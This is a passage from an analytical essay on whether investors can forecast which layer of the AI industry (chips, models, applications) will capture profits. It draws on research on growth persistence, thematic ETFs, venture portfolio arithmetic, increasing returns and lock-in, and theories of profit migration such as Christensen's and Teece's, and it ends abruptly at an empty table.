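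| Measure of growth | All companies | Technology and drug companies | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 8.5% | 3.1% |
| Operating income before depreciation | 3.6% | 5.3% | 3.1% |
| Profit (before extraordinary items) | 3.0% | 4.1% | 3.1% |

Sales growth lasted about twice as often as chance predicts, but profit growth didn't last. The 4.1% for technology and drug companies is 14 companies out of 331, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Even that may overstate their success, because the median they had to beat included slow-growing businesses such as utilities, and the figure leaves out companies that disappeared within the five years.

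A record of fast profit growth didn't help either. Among companies whose profits had grown faster than the median for three years in a row, 12.5% did it for another three years, exactly the share expected by chance. For sales growth, the share was 22.8%. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can increase its sales by cutting prices, whereas high profits attract competitors. Stock analysts' five-year forecasts were too optimistic on average and helped very little in predicting growth.

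Five good years in a row is a strict test, and even Microsoft narrowly missed the median in 1994. But allowing one bad year in six hardly changes the result for profit, with 9.9% of companies passing against 9.4% by chance. Chan and colleagues overstate the difficulty a little when they conclude that an investor's chances of identifying the next Microsoft are "about the same as the odds of winning the lottery". About one company in ten grew by more than 18% a year for ten years, so big winners aren't as rare as winning lottery tickets, and the data stop in 1998, before Google and Amazon became giants. This history gives investors some support for expecting a fast-growing AI company to keep increasing its revenue, but almost none for expecting steady growth in its profit.

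### Popular themes are often overpriced

Investors who forecast a company's growth correctly can still lose money if they pay too much for its shares. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company whose shares cost 100 times its annual earnings. If that ratio falls to a more normal 20 over ten years, earnings must grow by 29.2% a year, or about thirteenfold in total, for shareholders to earn 10% a year. Only about 5% of companies in their data grew that fast.

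Share prices contain some information about growth. De la O, Han and Myers (2023) studied why some companies' shares cost more than others relative to earnings. Differences in later earnings growth accounted for 25% of the variation, and differences in later returns for the other 75%. So when investors pay more for one company's earnings than another's, they get some extra growth but mostly lower returns. Some investors may accept lower returns because they think the company is safer, but overpricing would produce the same pattern.

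Funds built around a theme test broad bets more directly. Shares in an exchange-traded fund, or ETF, trade on a stock exchange, and most ETFs follow a published list of stocks. In *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space* (2022), Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues examined 1,007 ETFs that held US shares between 1993 and 2019. They classed as specialized the 499 that covered one industry or a theme such as clean energy or artificial intelligence. The other 508 followed broad market indexes.

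For each month, Ben-David and colleagues calculated the return on all the specialized funds launched in the previous five years. They compared it with the expected return on shares with similar risks, using a standard model that accounts for the overall market, company size, price relative to book value and recent price trends. The new specialized funds fell short by about 6% a year, or about 30% over their first five years. Before adjusting for risk, they earned about as much as a risk-free investment, so the 30% shortfall doesn't mean that investors lost 30% of their money. New broad funds earned about 0.3 percentage points a month more.

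The shortfall depends on the risk model and is nearer 4% a year under some of the more elaborate ones. Fees explain very little of it, since specialized funds charged only about 0.15 percentage points a year more than broad ones. Investors tended to withdraw their money after poor results, which suggests they weren't accepting low returns in exchange for protection against some other risk, an explanation Ben-David and colleagues considered. By the end of 2019, 30% of the specialized funds had closed, compared with 17% of the broad ones.

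The timing of the launches explains the losses better. The shares in a specialized fund had typically risen a lot and received favourable press coverage before the fund opened. Fund companies were selling shares that investors already wanted and that had become expensive. After the first five years, the shortfall was no longer statistically significant.

Some of the themes may well have been based on correct views about technology or customer demand. The study covers only listed shares, so it can't show how much venture investors overpay for start-ups in a fashionable layer.

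### A few large wins can pay for many failures

Venture investors can reasonably object to much of this evidence, because they don't need to be right about most companies, or rank them well, as long as they own a few that grow enormously. A test that treats every mistake equally may therefore not measure the ability that matters to them.

The Kickstarter results support this. Csaszar and colleagues compared the money raised by each forecaster's top five projects with the money raised by the true top five. Although the managers' combined ranking was barely better than guessing overall, its top five raised 85% as much as the true top five. The best investor's picks raised about 50% as much, and five random projects would raise 19% as much on average.

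Most of that difference comes from two projects, a control ring for heavy keyboard users and a modular vacuum cleaner, which raised 69% of all the money. The managers must have ranked both in their top five, because a top five missing either one could capture at most 66%. The best investor must have missed one. The managers' result is impressive, but two projects are weak evidence that they can find rare winners in general.

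A hypothetical venture fund shows how rare wins can pay, and how betting on one layer affects the fund's returns. The fund buys 21 equal stakes in AI start-ups. One of the three layers will win, and all three are equally likely. Each company in the winning layer has an independent 15% chance of returning 60 times the money invested in it. All other companies return nothing.

Each stake has a 1/3 × 0.15 = 5% chance of success, so the fund is wrong about 19 companies in 20 on average. But each success returns 60 times the money, so the expected return is 0.05 × 60, or three times the money invested. A success rate of one in 60 would be enough to break even. If a successful company returned only 20 times the money, the fund would need the full 5% success rate to break even.

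The fund can buy seven stakes in each layer or put all 21 in one. With equally likely layers, the expected return is threefold either way, but the risks are very different. A fund that spreads its stakes always has seven companies in the winning layer, and it has no win at all only if all seven fail:

0.85⁷ ≈ 32%

A fund that concentrates on one layer has no win if it picks the wrong layer, or if it picks the right one and all 21 companies fail:

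2/3 + 1/3 × 0.85²¹ ≈ 68%

If the concentrated fund picks the right layer, it returns nine times its investment on average, so its expected return is nine times the probability of picking that layer. The spread fund's return doesn't depend on picking the right layer.

| Strategy | Chance that the chosen layer wins | Expected return | Chance of no win at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven stakes in each layer | – | 3 times | 32% |
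| All 21 stakes in one layer | 25% | 2.25 times | 76% |
| All 21 stakes in one layer | 33% | 3 times | 68% |
| All 21 stakes in one layer | 50% | 4.5 times | 52% |
| All 21 stakes in one layer | 70% | 6.3 times | 32% |

So forecasting the winning layer raises the expected return only if the investor has a better than one-in-three chance of being right. Even with a 50% chance, which would be very good, the investor is more likely than not to end up with nothing. The chance has to reach about 70% before the fund concentrated in one layer is as safe as the fund spread across layers. Large payoffs can justify owning many risky companies, even though they don't by themselves justify choosing ones that will all fail for the same reason.

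Funds that each concentrate on one layer may suit an institution that invests in several of them. Suppose a pension fund backs three venture funds, each with 21 stakes in a different layer. The chance that none of the 63 companies succeeds is only about 3%. If all three funds choose the same layer, the chance that none succeeds is about 67%, hardly better than with a single fund. Specialized funds can therefore be safe as a group, provided they don't all follow popular opinion into the same layer.

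Popularity also raises prices. If start-ups in the favoured layer cost twice as much, a successful stake returns 30 times the money instead of 60. An investor who puts everything in that layer then needs a two-in-three chance of being right to expect a threefold return.

The example exaggerates how much layers matter. Infrastructure had the highest gross profit in late 2026, but early investors in Anthropic, a model-layer company, did extremely well. If companies in the second-best layer can still produce huge returns, picking the wrong layer is less disastrous than in the example, but picking the right one is also worth less. The example also assumes that the fund invests everything at once, while real investors can hold some money back until they know more.

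### Do specialist investors have foresight?

Venture investors may do better if they specialize in a few industries. *Specialization and Success* (Gompers, Kovner and Lerner, 2009) found a strong positive relationship between how specialized a firm's individual investors were and how successful the firm was. If the individuals were specialists, it mattered much less whether the firm was. A firm could therefore cover many industries and still benefit, as long as each investor stuck to a few.

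Generalists seemed to do worse because they divided their money poorly between industries and chose poorly within each one. Choosing well within an industry has little to do with predicting layers. An investor who has spent ten years on business software may recognize a weak product or know which founders are capable without knowing whether applications will earn more than models. Dividing money well between industries looks more like foresight about layers, but an investor can also get better at it by reacting quickly to changes that have already happened.

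An earlier paper by Gompers, Kovner and colleagues suggests that specialists do react this way. When the stock market signalled good opportunities in an industry, the venture firms with the most experience there increased their investment the most, without a significant fall in their success rate. Firms with plenty of experience in other industries reacted less. This signal was public, so the experienced firms didn't have to predict the boom. They seem to have been better able to use it, perhaps because they already knew the companies.

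However, when Scott, Shu and Lubynsky studied how well experts as a group could predict which ventures would be commercially viable, they found that industry-specific and scientific expertise wasn't critical. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that specialist investors succeed mainly by evaluating products better. They may have other advantages, such as hearing about the best companies first or being the investors founders want.

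The best evidence on foresight comes from firms that succeed repeatedly. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson studied 46,013 venture investments made between 1961 and 2008 (figure from IESE Business School's 2019 summary). Firms' early successes seemed to come from investing in the right industries and regions at the right times. If that had been foresight, the firms should have kept choosing the right ones, but they didn't, and their performance didn't improve with experience either.

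Successful firms kept succeeding, but Nanda and colleagues attribute this largely to better access to deals. After an early win, a firm saw more good deals, became better connected to other investors, joined larger investor groups and put more of its money into later funding rounds, when companies have more of a record. An early lucky bet could therefore improve a firm's results for years, even if the firm made no more correct predictions about industries.

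If there are three layers and three firms each put everything in a different one, one firm has to pick the winner, even if all three chose at random. That firm will probably look far-sighted, and founders may bring it their best companies. The other two may struggle to raise another fund.

The advantage of specialization is also uncertain. An analysis of PitchBook data on 451 US venture funds started between 1996 and 2015 found no significant link between specialization and performance. Technology and health-care specialists didn't significantly outperform once the analysis allowed for market conditions and sector performance. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gompers, Kovner and Lerner, who found that the specialization of individual investors mattered most, because you can't tell from a fund's mix of industries whether each partner is a specialist.

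Investors have moved money towards specialists anyway. Decile Group, a company that serves venture fund managers, reports that about 89% of the venture funds that received commitments in the first half of 2026 had a specialist focus, and that AI was among the leading sectors. It attributes this preference to specialists' better access to deals, stronger relationships with founders and better judgment of risks and opportunities in their sector. A fund can have these advantages without being able to predict which AI layer will win. And if many of the new AI funds favour the same layer, institutions that invest in several of them are less diversified than they appear.

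## Why early leads make winners hard to predict

A lucky early win can help a venture firm for years by bringing it better deals. Early luck can help products too. If people choose a messaging app because their friends use it, or developers write software for the computer with the most users, each sale makes the next one more likely. Economists call this increasing returns. A small lead in such a market can grow very large, so predicting the winner requires predicting who will get that small lead.

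### Two technologies and a random queue

The economist Brian Arthur built the best-known model of this kind of market in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, people replace an outdated machine one at a time, and each chooses technology A or B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they choose in random order. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

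Suppose technologies A and B are competing, people get 5.5 points more from the one they naturally prefer, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value. At first everyone follows their own preference, so A's lead goes up and down like a running count of heads minus tails. But once A is six adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A. That widens the gap, so B never gets another customer, an outcome economists call lock-in.

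With these numbers, lock-in takes 36 adopters on average. If A is ahead by x before then, its chance of winning is (6 + x) ÷ 12, which is 50% at the start, 75% with a lead of three and 92% with a lead of five. Someone who knows both technologies, everyone's preferences and the exact rule still can't do better than 50% at the start, because the result depends on the order in which people arrive. But they can be certain that one technology will take the whole market. A forecaster can therefore be right that a market will have a dominant company without being able to predict which one.

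Without increasing returns, the result of the same random queue is easy to forecast. Everyone follows their own preference, so after 1,000 adopters A's share will usually be within about 3 percentage points of 50%.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, defines small events as those too fine for the observer's model to include, whether or not they are random in any deeper sense. One example is the American car industry, where petrol seems to have gained its decisive edge over steam between 1896 and 1898. One or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the time, and manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol cars and built them in larger numbers. Arthur cautiously cites engineering studies suggesting that a fully developed steam car might have been as good or better.

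### The urn

In Arthur's model, one technology ends up with all the new customers. A simpler model, Pólya's urn, can end with any split between red and white balls. The urn starts with one ball of each colour. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour.

After two draws, the three possible results are equally likely. The chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the chance of two whites is the same, and the remaining third is one of each. The lecture notes *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) prove that after any number of draws, every possible count of red is equally likely. The share of red eventually settles because each new ball changes it less than the one before, but at the start every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

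Early draws quickly narrow the possibilities. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the exact distribution of the final share, which depends only on the balls now in the urn. With r red and w white balls, the expected final share of red is r ÷ (r + w), and its standard deviation is

√(rw ÷ ((r + w)²(r + w + 1)))

If 8 of the first 10 draws are red, the urn holds 9 red balls and 3 white ones. Red's expected final share is 75%, and the standard deviation is √(27 ÷ (144 × 13)), or 12 percentage points.

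| Draws so far | Expected final share of red | Standard deviation | Chance that red ends with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 29 points | 50% |
| 1, red | 67% | 24 points | 75% |
| 10, of which 8 red | 75% | 12 points | 97% |
| 100, of which 75 red | 75% | 4 points | Over 99.9% |

Understanding the rule perfectly doesn't help anyone forecast the result before the first draw, but after 100 draws an observer can forecast it well without understanding the rule. It's much easier to predict which colour will have the majority than how large the majority will be. Averaged over all possible results, the colour ahead after ten draws keeps a long-run majority about 88% of the time (counting a tie as a coin toss).

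Other investors can see the first ten draws too, so if red and white were companies, red's shares would probably already be expensive.

### Eight versions of the same market

Nobody can rerun history to check whether Google or Facebook would have won again from the same starting point. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running a small market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs by unknown bands.

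Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers used each song's share of downloads in this independent group as a measure of its quality. They randomly divided the other participants among eight "worlds", where people also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, people in the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded song at the top.

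In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's market share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, so differences in taste between groups don't explain the variation. The ranked list increased both inequality and unpredictability.

Quality still mattered, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Average songs varied most in rank, while the best songs varied most in market share. Someone who judged songs well could therefore have avoided the flops but would have struggled to predict which good song would become a huge hit. An investor has a similar problem if most of the profit comes from a few very successful investments.

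A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity has the same effect. The researchers reversed the download counts so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the reversal didn't last for the market as a whole.

These songs were free, and nobody lost anything by choosing a bad one. A company buying expensive software has more reason to test it first, so quality should matter more. But Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it.

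### How much of success can anyone predict?

The Music Lab experiment shows that luck matters but doesn't measure how accurate a good forecast could be. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, using 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular websites. They tried to predict how many times users would retweet each one, using only information available before the first retweet. They trained their models on the first three weeks of the month and tested them on the last week.

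They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. It is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average every time and 1 for a perfect model. The best model scored 0.48, on the tweets with the fullest information, so its typical error was still 72% (√(1 − 0.48)) of the error from guessing the average.

Information about the content was almost useless for prediction. Models given the website, the subject and even the same link's past success scored below 0.05. A model that used only how often people had retweeted the author's earlier tweets predicted nearly as well as one that used all the information.

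The unexplained half could be luck or missing information. To separate the two, Martin and colleagues simulated a network of 7 million users in which they knew exactly how contagious each product was and who started spreading it. With identical products, a perfect forecaster would score 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15% between products, the highest possible score fell to 0.60. More contagious products occasionally spread enormously, and no forecaster could tell which ones would. Small errors in judging contagiousness also lowered the score considerably. In one set of simulations, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error grew from 20% to 30%.

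These limits don't apply to every market or every question. R² depends heavily on a few enormous successes, and predicting a rough order is easier than predicting exact sizes. In the Kickstarter test, the best AI model correctly ordered 79% of project pairs from descriptions alone, even though backers can influence one another. Unlike a tweet, a company's product can also improve after launch.

Martin and colleagues also explain why some claims about prediction sound better than they are. Many successful forecasts of online popularity rely on "peeking", their term for looking at how well something is already doing. Film studios do this when they forecast total ticket sales from the opening weekend. An investor who backs the current leader is also peeking. This can work, as the urn shows, but it doesn't help anyone choose which company to fund before there is a leader.

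### Does the better product win anyway?

If early luck can lock in a bad product, judging quality won't be enough to predict the winner. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) argues that this kind of lock-in is rare. In one of Arthur's examples, the first customer gets 10 points from technology A and 4 from B, but B becomes better once more than 30 people have adopted it. Customers who look only at their own immediate payoff all choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that B's owner can foresee the later profit and pay early customers to choose B. Customers may also choose B without being paid if they know how the payoffs will change and expect many others to join.

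The reply is convincing for technologies that somebody owns. Arthur's model deliberately excludes them by assuming that technologies are open to everyone, that nobody can set their prices strategically, and that customers choose once and can't wait. Some real markets, such as nuclear power, come closer to these assumptions. A power company can't easily replace a reactor when a better one appears. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light-water reactors came to dominate largely because of early adoption and heavy development, despite their reputation as inferior to other designs.

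Liebowitz and Margolis mainly dispute the claim that markets settle on worse products, but investors need to know whether anyone can predict the winner. They accept that a market might settle arbitrarily on one of two equally good products and then stay with it. Nothing is wasted in that case, but the winner is just as hard to predict as when the market settles on the worse product.

Their main historical case does suggest that a better product can overcome an early lead. Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. People wanted to swap and rent tapes, so Betamax should have benefited from increasing returns. But Sony's paperback-sized cassette held less tape than the larger cassette of the rival VHS format. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling a VHS machine that could record for four hours, twice as long as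 the Betamax of the time. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. A forecaster could have predicted this, since RCA had already said publicly that a successful home recorder needed to record for at least two hours.

In *Does Quality Win?*, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) found the same pattern in 19 markets for personal computer products and services, such as word processors, web browsers and microprocessors. They measured quality from reviews in computer magazines and compared it with market share over time. The market leader changed often, usually soon after another product had become the best. The best products came to dominate, rather than the first to enter. In a later summary, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2014) report that better entrants took the lead within three to five years.

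The researchers also found that network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, strengthened the advantage of quality. They argue that this happens because some customers judge products carefully and others copy their colleagues. When the careful customers move to a better product, some of the copiers see that most of their colleagues now use it, so they switch too. If nobody judged quality, the copiers would stay with whichever product came first.

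Despite its more sceptical title, Ratchford's (2009) commentary *Quality May Not Win* calls the evidence for software compelling. The balance between quality and network effects may differ in other markets. In *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, Gretz and Basuroy (2013) studied American video games from 1995 to 2007 and concluded that the importance of each depends on how far a product generation is through its life cycle.

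The study by Tellis and colleagues is good evidence against backing a company just because it was first. It is less useful for forecasting, because it compares market share with product quality at the time. An investor in 1990 would have needed to know which word processor reviewers would prefer in 1994. Most of the 19 markets had only two or three brands with usable data, so the study can't show how many good products failed before anyone tracked their sales.

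### How well AI markets fit

The market for AI models breaks several of Arthur's assumptions. Model makers own their products and cut prices to win customers. Customers can change models, and many can do so without rebuilding their software. So far, the market also looks more like Tellis's markets than Arthur's. OpenAI had the industry's most famous early lead, but Anthropic passed it in quarterly revenue about three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared.

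A variant of the urn shows why it matters that customers use several models at once. Each draw adds three balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour, as if each new customer gave most of their business to one model and some to its rival. Pemantle describes a theorem showing that the share of red in such urns always ends up at 50%, whatever happened early on. In this urn, an early lead shrinks by about half, on average, each time the number of draws quadruples. The combined quarterly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew more than fivefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so in a market like this urn, a lead could shrink by more than half in a year.

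The effect on lock-in depends on the size of the second purchase. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of one colour and only one of the other, the share still reaches 50% eventually, but the total number of draws must grow by a factor of about 2⁵⁰⁰ to halve an early lead. A company that tries a second model once a year has almost no effect on lock-in, while one that regularly sends it a quarter of its work has a large effect. An investor would need to know how customers divide their spending, not just how many use several models.

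Increasing returns may be stronger in other parts of the stack. For chips, the OECD lists learning from production, high switching costs and the software already written for existing products. These could help explain why Nvidia has stayed so far ahead, but a chip shortage would also protect the leader, and the two effects are hard to tell apart until the shortage ends. For applications, the OECD lists network effects, bundling with established products and default settings that steer users to one service.

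Switching costs and increasing returns are easy to confuse. The context graph that Foundation Capital expects application companies to build would make it hard for a customer to leave, but it wouldn't necessarily make the product more attractive to the next customer. With switching costs alone, ten legal software companies can survive by each keeping its own customers. For one of them to take the whole market, it would also need increasing returns, with each new customer improving the product for everyone else, perhaps through shared data.

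The market for AI models could still move closer to Arthur's model. The OECD warns that switching may become more expensive as AI agents are integrated more deeply into companies' computer systems and as security concerns push customers towards bundled products. It also lists AI that helps to improve itself as a possible source of lasting leadership. If a better model helps its maker build the next one faster, a small lead in quality could grow even if every customer switched freely. The OECD's data up to April 2026 show little sign of this, since developers typically kept their place among the best models for only a few months. If they began to keep it for much longer, early leads would predict the eventual winner better.

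## Why profit moves between layers and the layers change

An investor can correctly predict which company will lead a layer and still lose money if the layer stops being profitable. Several business researchers have tried to explain why profit moves from one part of an industry to another. Their theories are specific enough to use for forecasting, and the IBM personal computer is a good case for comparing them.

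In the early 1980s, IBM had 70% of the mainframe market and 95% of its profits, according to *Skate to Where the Money Will Be* (Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden, 2001). IBM gave its PC team one year to build the machine, so the team used mostly standard parts, with a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. The PC went on sale in 1981 and was an immediate success. Other companies soon sold machines that ran the same programs, and Intel and Microsoft ended up with most of the computer industry's profits.

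### Profit moves to whatever isn't good enough

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School and Michael Raynor explained this shift in their book *The Innovator's Solution*. Christensen also set out the reasoning in a 2004 talk, which Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014) transcribes. As a forecasting procedure, it has four steps:

1. Ask whether the product is good enough for most customers.
2. While it isn't, expect the profit to go to companies that design the whole product. They get the best performance because they can adjust each part to fit the others.
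3. Once it is, expect customers to stop paying extra for improvements and to care more about speed and choice. Companies then standardize how the parts fit together, so anyone can buy the parts and assemble the product.
4. Find the part that still limits performance, and expect profit to move to its maker.

Mainframes were at step 2. IBM designed the whole machine, and its suppliers earned very little. When PCs reached step 4, IBM still designed computers, but the profit had moved to the processor and the operating system. An engineer at Compaq could try to beat Dell with a faster processor or a larger disk, but Dell could buy the same parts. The processor and the operating system determined how good the computer was, so Intel and Microsoft, rather than Compaq, could charge for improvements.

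Christensen called the general rule the law of conservation of modularity, though Every, a business publication, gives its original name as the law of conservation of attractive profits. Under this rule, when one layer becomes interchangeable, a neighbouring layer becomes harder to copy and more profitable. But most layers have a neighbour on each side, and profit can move to either. In the PC, it moved down into the parts, while Christensen thought that with Linux, a free operating system, it moved up to companies such as Google that built on it. So even if AI models become interchangeable, we can't tell from the rule alone whether the profit will go up to applications or down to chips and data centres.

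### Profit goes to the owner of the scarce asset

The economist David Teece asked why companies that invent a product often lose the profit to others. The British company EMI invented the CAT scanner, which makes cross-sectional images of the body, and launched it in the United States in 1973. EMI left the business within eight years. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI couldn't provide, while General Electric could copy the scanner and already had the staff to sell and support it.

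In Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper, the forecaster first asks how easily rivals can copy the product. If patents or secrecy protect it well, the inventor will probably keep the profit for some time. If they don't, the forecaster waits until the market has settled on a basic design, then lists the complementary assets, which are the other things the product needs to succeed, such as factories, distribution, repairs or software. The profit goes to whoever owns an asset that is scarce and slow to build, since assets that many companies can supply won't earn much.

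Teece cited the IBM PC as a success for IBM itself. The technology was ordinary, but IBM had a trusted name and access to shops. It also published technical details that encouraged others to write software. By mid-1983, IBM estimated that at least 3,000 hardware and software products were available for the PC. Teece knew that compatible machines had slowed IBM's growth, but he thought IBM's return on its investment must still have been attractive.

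He may well have been right about that return, though most of the industry's profit later went elsewhere. His theory can also explain Microsoft's success. The thousands of programs became the scarce asset. Because they ran on any compatible machine, they protected Microsoft's operating system but no longer IBM. But to predict this, an analyst in 1983 would have had to guess that the software would stay scarce and that IBM's name would lose its value.

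### A neighbour absorbs the product

*Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2011) describes how a company can lose a market that network effects seemed to protect. A platform with many of the same users bundles the company's function with its own product. The company loses access to users, and the network effects start to help the platform instead. A forecaster using this theory looks for a neighbouring platform that already has the customers and could add the company's function.

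For the PC, the theory is most useful for predicting what Microsoft would do once it controlled the operating system. In 1998, RealNetworks had more than 90% of the market for streaming-media software, and Microsoft competed with RealNetworks by including a media player with Windows.

A bundler can eliminate a specialist's profit even with a worse product. Suppose a law firm thinks a specialist's AI assistant is worth $30 a month per lawyer, and a weaker one is worth $20. If the weaker one comes free with the firm's office software, the firm will pay at most $10 for the specialist's. If the specialist spends $12 a month per lawyer on computing, it can't make a profit.

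Bundling AI is more expensive than bundling a media player, though, because the bundler pays for computing every time someone uses it. If the free assistant costs $8 a month per user, giving it to 10 million people costs $80 million a month. The bundler has to recover that money by raising the price of the bundle, limiting use or keeping customers who would otherwise have left.

### The theories as forecasts

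These theories explain the PC well, but only after the forecaster knows which layer became scarce. Suppose a theory picks the right winner 90% of the time if the forecaster has identified the scarce layer, and the forecaster identifies it 40% of the time. When the forecaster has the wrong layer, it still wins 5% of the time, because the theory fails one time in ten and half of those failures happen to favour the chosen layer. The overall chance of a correct forecast is then

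0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 39%

which is only slightly better than choosing one of three layers at random.

Christensen made several forecasts in his 2004 talk, and one of them was very good. He expected Linux to fail on desktop computers, where it had to work with too many existing programs, but to spread through handheld devices and draw applications away from Microsoft. He added that he didn't know whether the forecast was true, only that the model predicted it. Android, which Google built on Linux, later dominated the smartphone market.

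Christensen also thought that ordinary processors were becoming a commodity. Chip factories could fit 60% more transistors into the same area each year, but circuit designers could use only 20% more. At those rates, the ratio of available to usable transistors grows about fourfold in five years, since (1.6 ÷ 1.2)⁵ ≈ 4.2. He made an exception for the most demanding uses, and AI later became one of them. In 2023, Bornstein and colleagues called AI progress "massively compute bound", and Nvidia's gross margin is now about 75%. The surplus of transistors may have been real in 2004, but only for what people then did with computers.

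Christensen expected profit in the car industry to move from manufacturers to the suppliers of complete subsystems. He thought General Motors and Ford had made IBM's mistake by selling off their parts businesses, Delphi and Visteon. Delphi filed for bankruptcy in 2005 and Visteon in 2009. These bankruptcies count against his forecast, although both companies had inherited high costs from their former owners, and General Motors also went bankrupt in 2009.

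The rule can also support opposite conclusions. Christensen had forecast that phones would become modular and that profits would move to chips and operating systems. When Nokia began almost giving away its operating system, he thought it was giving up the most profitable part. A student replied that, by the same rule, the move was clever, because a free, adaptable operating system would let Nokia keep earning money from its hardware.

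Teece predicted in his chapter that American companies probably would not succeed in the long run by designing products and leaving the manufacturing to firms in places like Taiwan, because most of the profit would go to low-cost manufacturers. Nvidia follows almost exactly this strategy with TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. But Teece was mainly worried about products that rivals can copy, and Nvidia's are evidently hard to copy, partly because so much software depends on them. Nvidia is therefore consistent with his theory, but an investor using it would have needed to know in advance which designs would stay hard to copy.

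### Christensen and the iPhone

Christensen's best-known forecast relied on his older theory of disruption, which predicts what happens when a new company enters a market. If the newcomer offers a better product, established companies fight to keep their best customers and usually win. If it offers a cheaper, worse product, they retreat to more profitable customers, and the newcomer improves its product until it takes over the market. In the 2004 talk, he said a newcomer with a better product had zero probability of building a successful growth business in an established market.

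In June 2007, BusinessWeek asked Christensen about the iPhone, which was about to go on sale. He classed it as a better phone, the kind of product Nokia and others had every reason to beat. Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* quotes his conclusion that "the probability of success is going to be limited". He was more accurate about Google in the same interview, saying it had "a pretty good run" ahead of it, according to a longer excerpt in *Clayton Christensen's Innovator's Dilemma says iPhone will fail*, posted by the blogger jeremy (2007).

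Christensen later admitted that he had been wrong about the iPhone. *What the iPhone wrought* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2012) quotes the New Yorker's explanation that he had seen it as "a fancy cell phone" and only later realized that it also threatened laptops. In a 2004 talk, he had said that ordinary phones were already good enough and would become modular, but that handheld devices like the BlackBerry weren't good enough and needed an integrated design. His rule therefore counted against Apple if the iPhone was a phone, but favoured Apple if it was a small computer.

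Critics still disagreed about the right category five years later. Digitopoly's *Clay Christensen on the iPhone* (2012) questions whether the iPhone replaced many computers and argues that Apple simply made a better portable device. Established phone makers could have built much of it, but their customers said they wanted to keep keyboards. On this view, knowing whether a product is disruptive isn't enough to predict its success.

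Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks the problem was the type of customer. Businesses bought about three-quarters of PCs in the 1990s, and they compared measurable features and prices. Consumers also care about the experience of using a product, which Thompson argues can never be too good. That would explain why Christensen's warnings about Apple in 2006 and 2012, which did use the modularity rule, also failed. It would also make the rule more reliable for AI models that businesses buy by the token than for chatbots. But Thompson proposed this exception after Apple had already succeeded.

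A few famous misses don't prove that disruption theory is useless. Asymco's *Misdiagnosing Failure* (2010) quotes an article about a researcher named Thurston, who tested the theory's predictions and found them right 85% of the time. But Christensen estimated that only two in ten venture investments succeed, and in a sample with that success rate, always predicting failure would be right 80% of the time.

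*What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) still presents disruption theory as a powerful tool for predicting which newcomers will succeed. Digitopoly's *The easy target that is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2014) had already argued that using the theory this way conflicts with the theory itself. Established companies face a dilemma because they can't tell which unproven technology will matter, and betting on the wrong one is expensive. If the theory could reliably identify the right one, much of the dilemma would disappear.

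### Companies move into each other's layers

Theories about layers are harder to apply to AI because companies often don't stay in one layer. OpenAI and Anthropic sell assistants and coding agents as well as models. Invisible Technologies, an AI company with its own services to sell, points out that a start-up using OpenAI's model pays OpenAI's profit margin, a cost OpenAI doesn't have when it uses the model in its own assistant.

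Application companies have moved in the other direction, into models. A start-up rents a model while it is small but has reason to build or host its own once it grows. Bornstein and colleagues called this "graduation risk" for model makers, many of which got most of their revenue from a few such customers. Character.ai, which runs a chatbot app, trained its own language models. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, released a coding model called Composer in October 2025. The cloud providers Amazon and Google both work in all three layers. The OECD warns that companies spanning several layers can favour their own products and make it harder for customers to leave.

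Christensen's rule and the bundling theory both explain why model makers sell finished products, but they lead to different forecasts. Under Christensen's rule, companies that design the model and the product together have an advantage because models aren't good enough yet, and they should lose it to specialists once models are. Under the bundling theory, model makers are using their existing customers to enter neighbouring markets, and they could keep their advantage long after models stop improving noticeably. If customers still choose a model maker's product when a rival offers an equally good model at a lower price, bundling or switching costs are the more likely explanation.

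Bornstein and colleagues thought companies that owned both model and application would probably win where the AI itself was the main difference between products, but they expected specialists at each layer where AI was one feature among many. This is more useful than a single forecast for the whole industry, but someone still has to judge which case fits a given product, and that can change as models improve.

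### The map changes too

The number of layers has also grown since 2023, and the same names now refer to different things.

| Source | Layers, from the bottom up |
|---|---|
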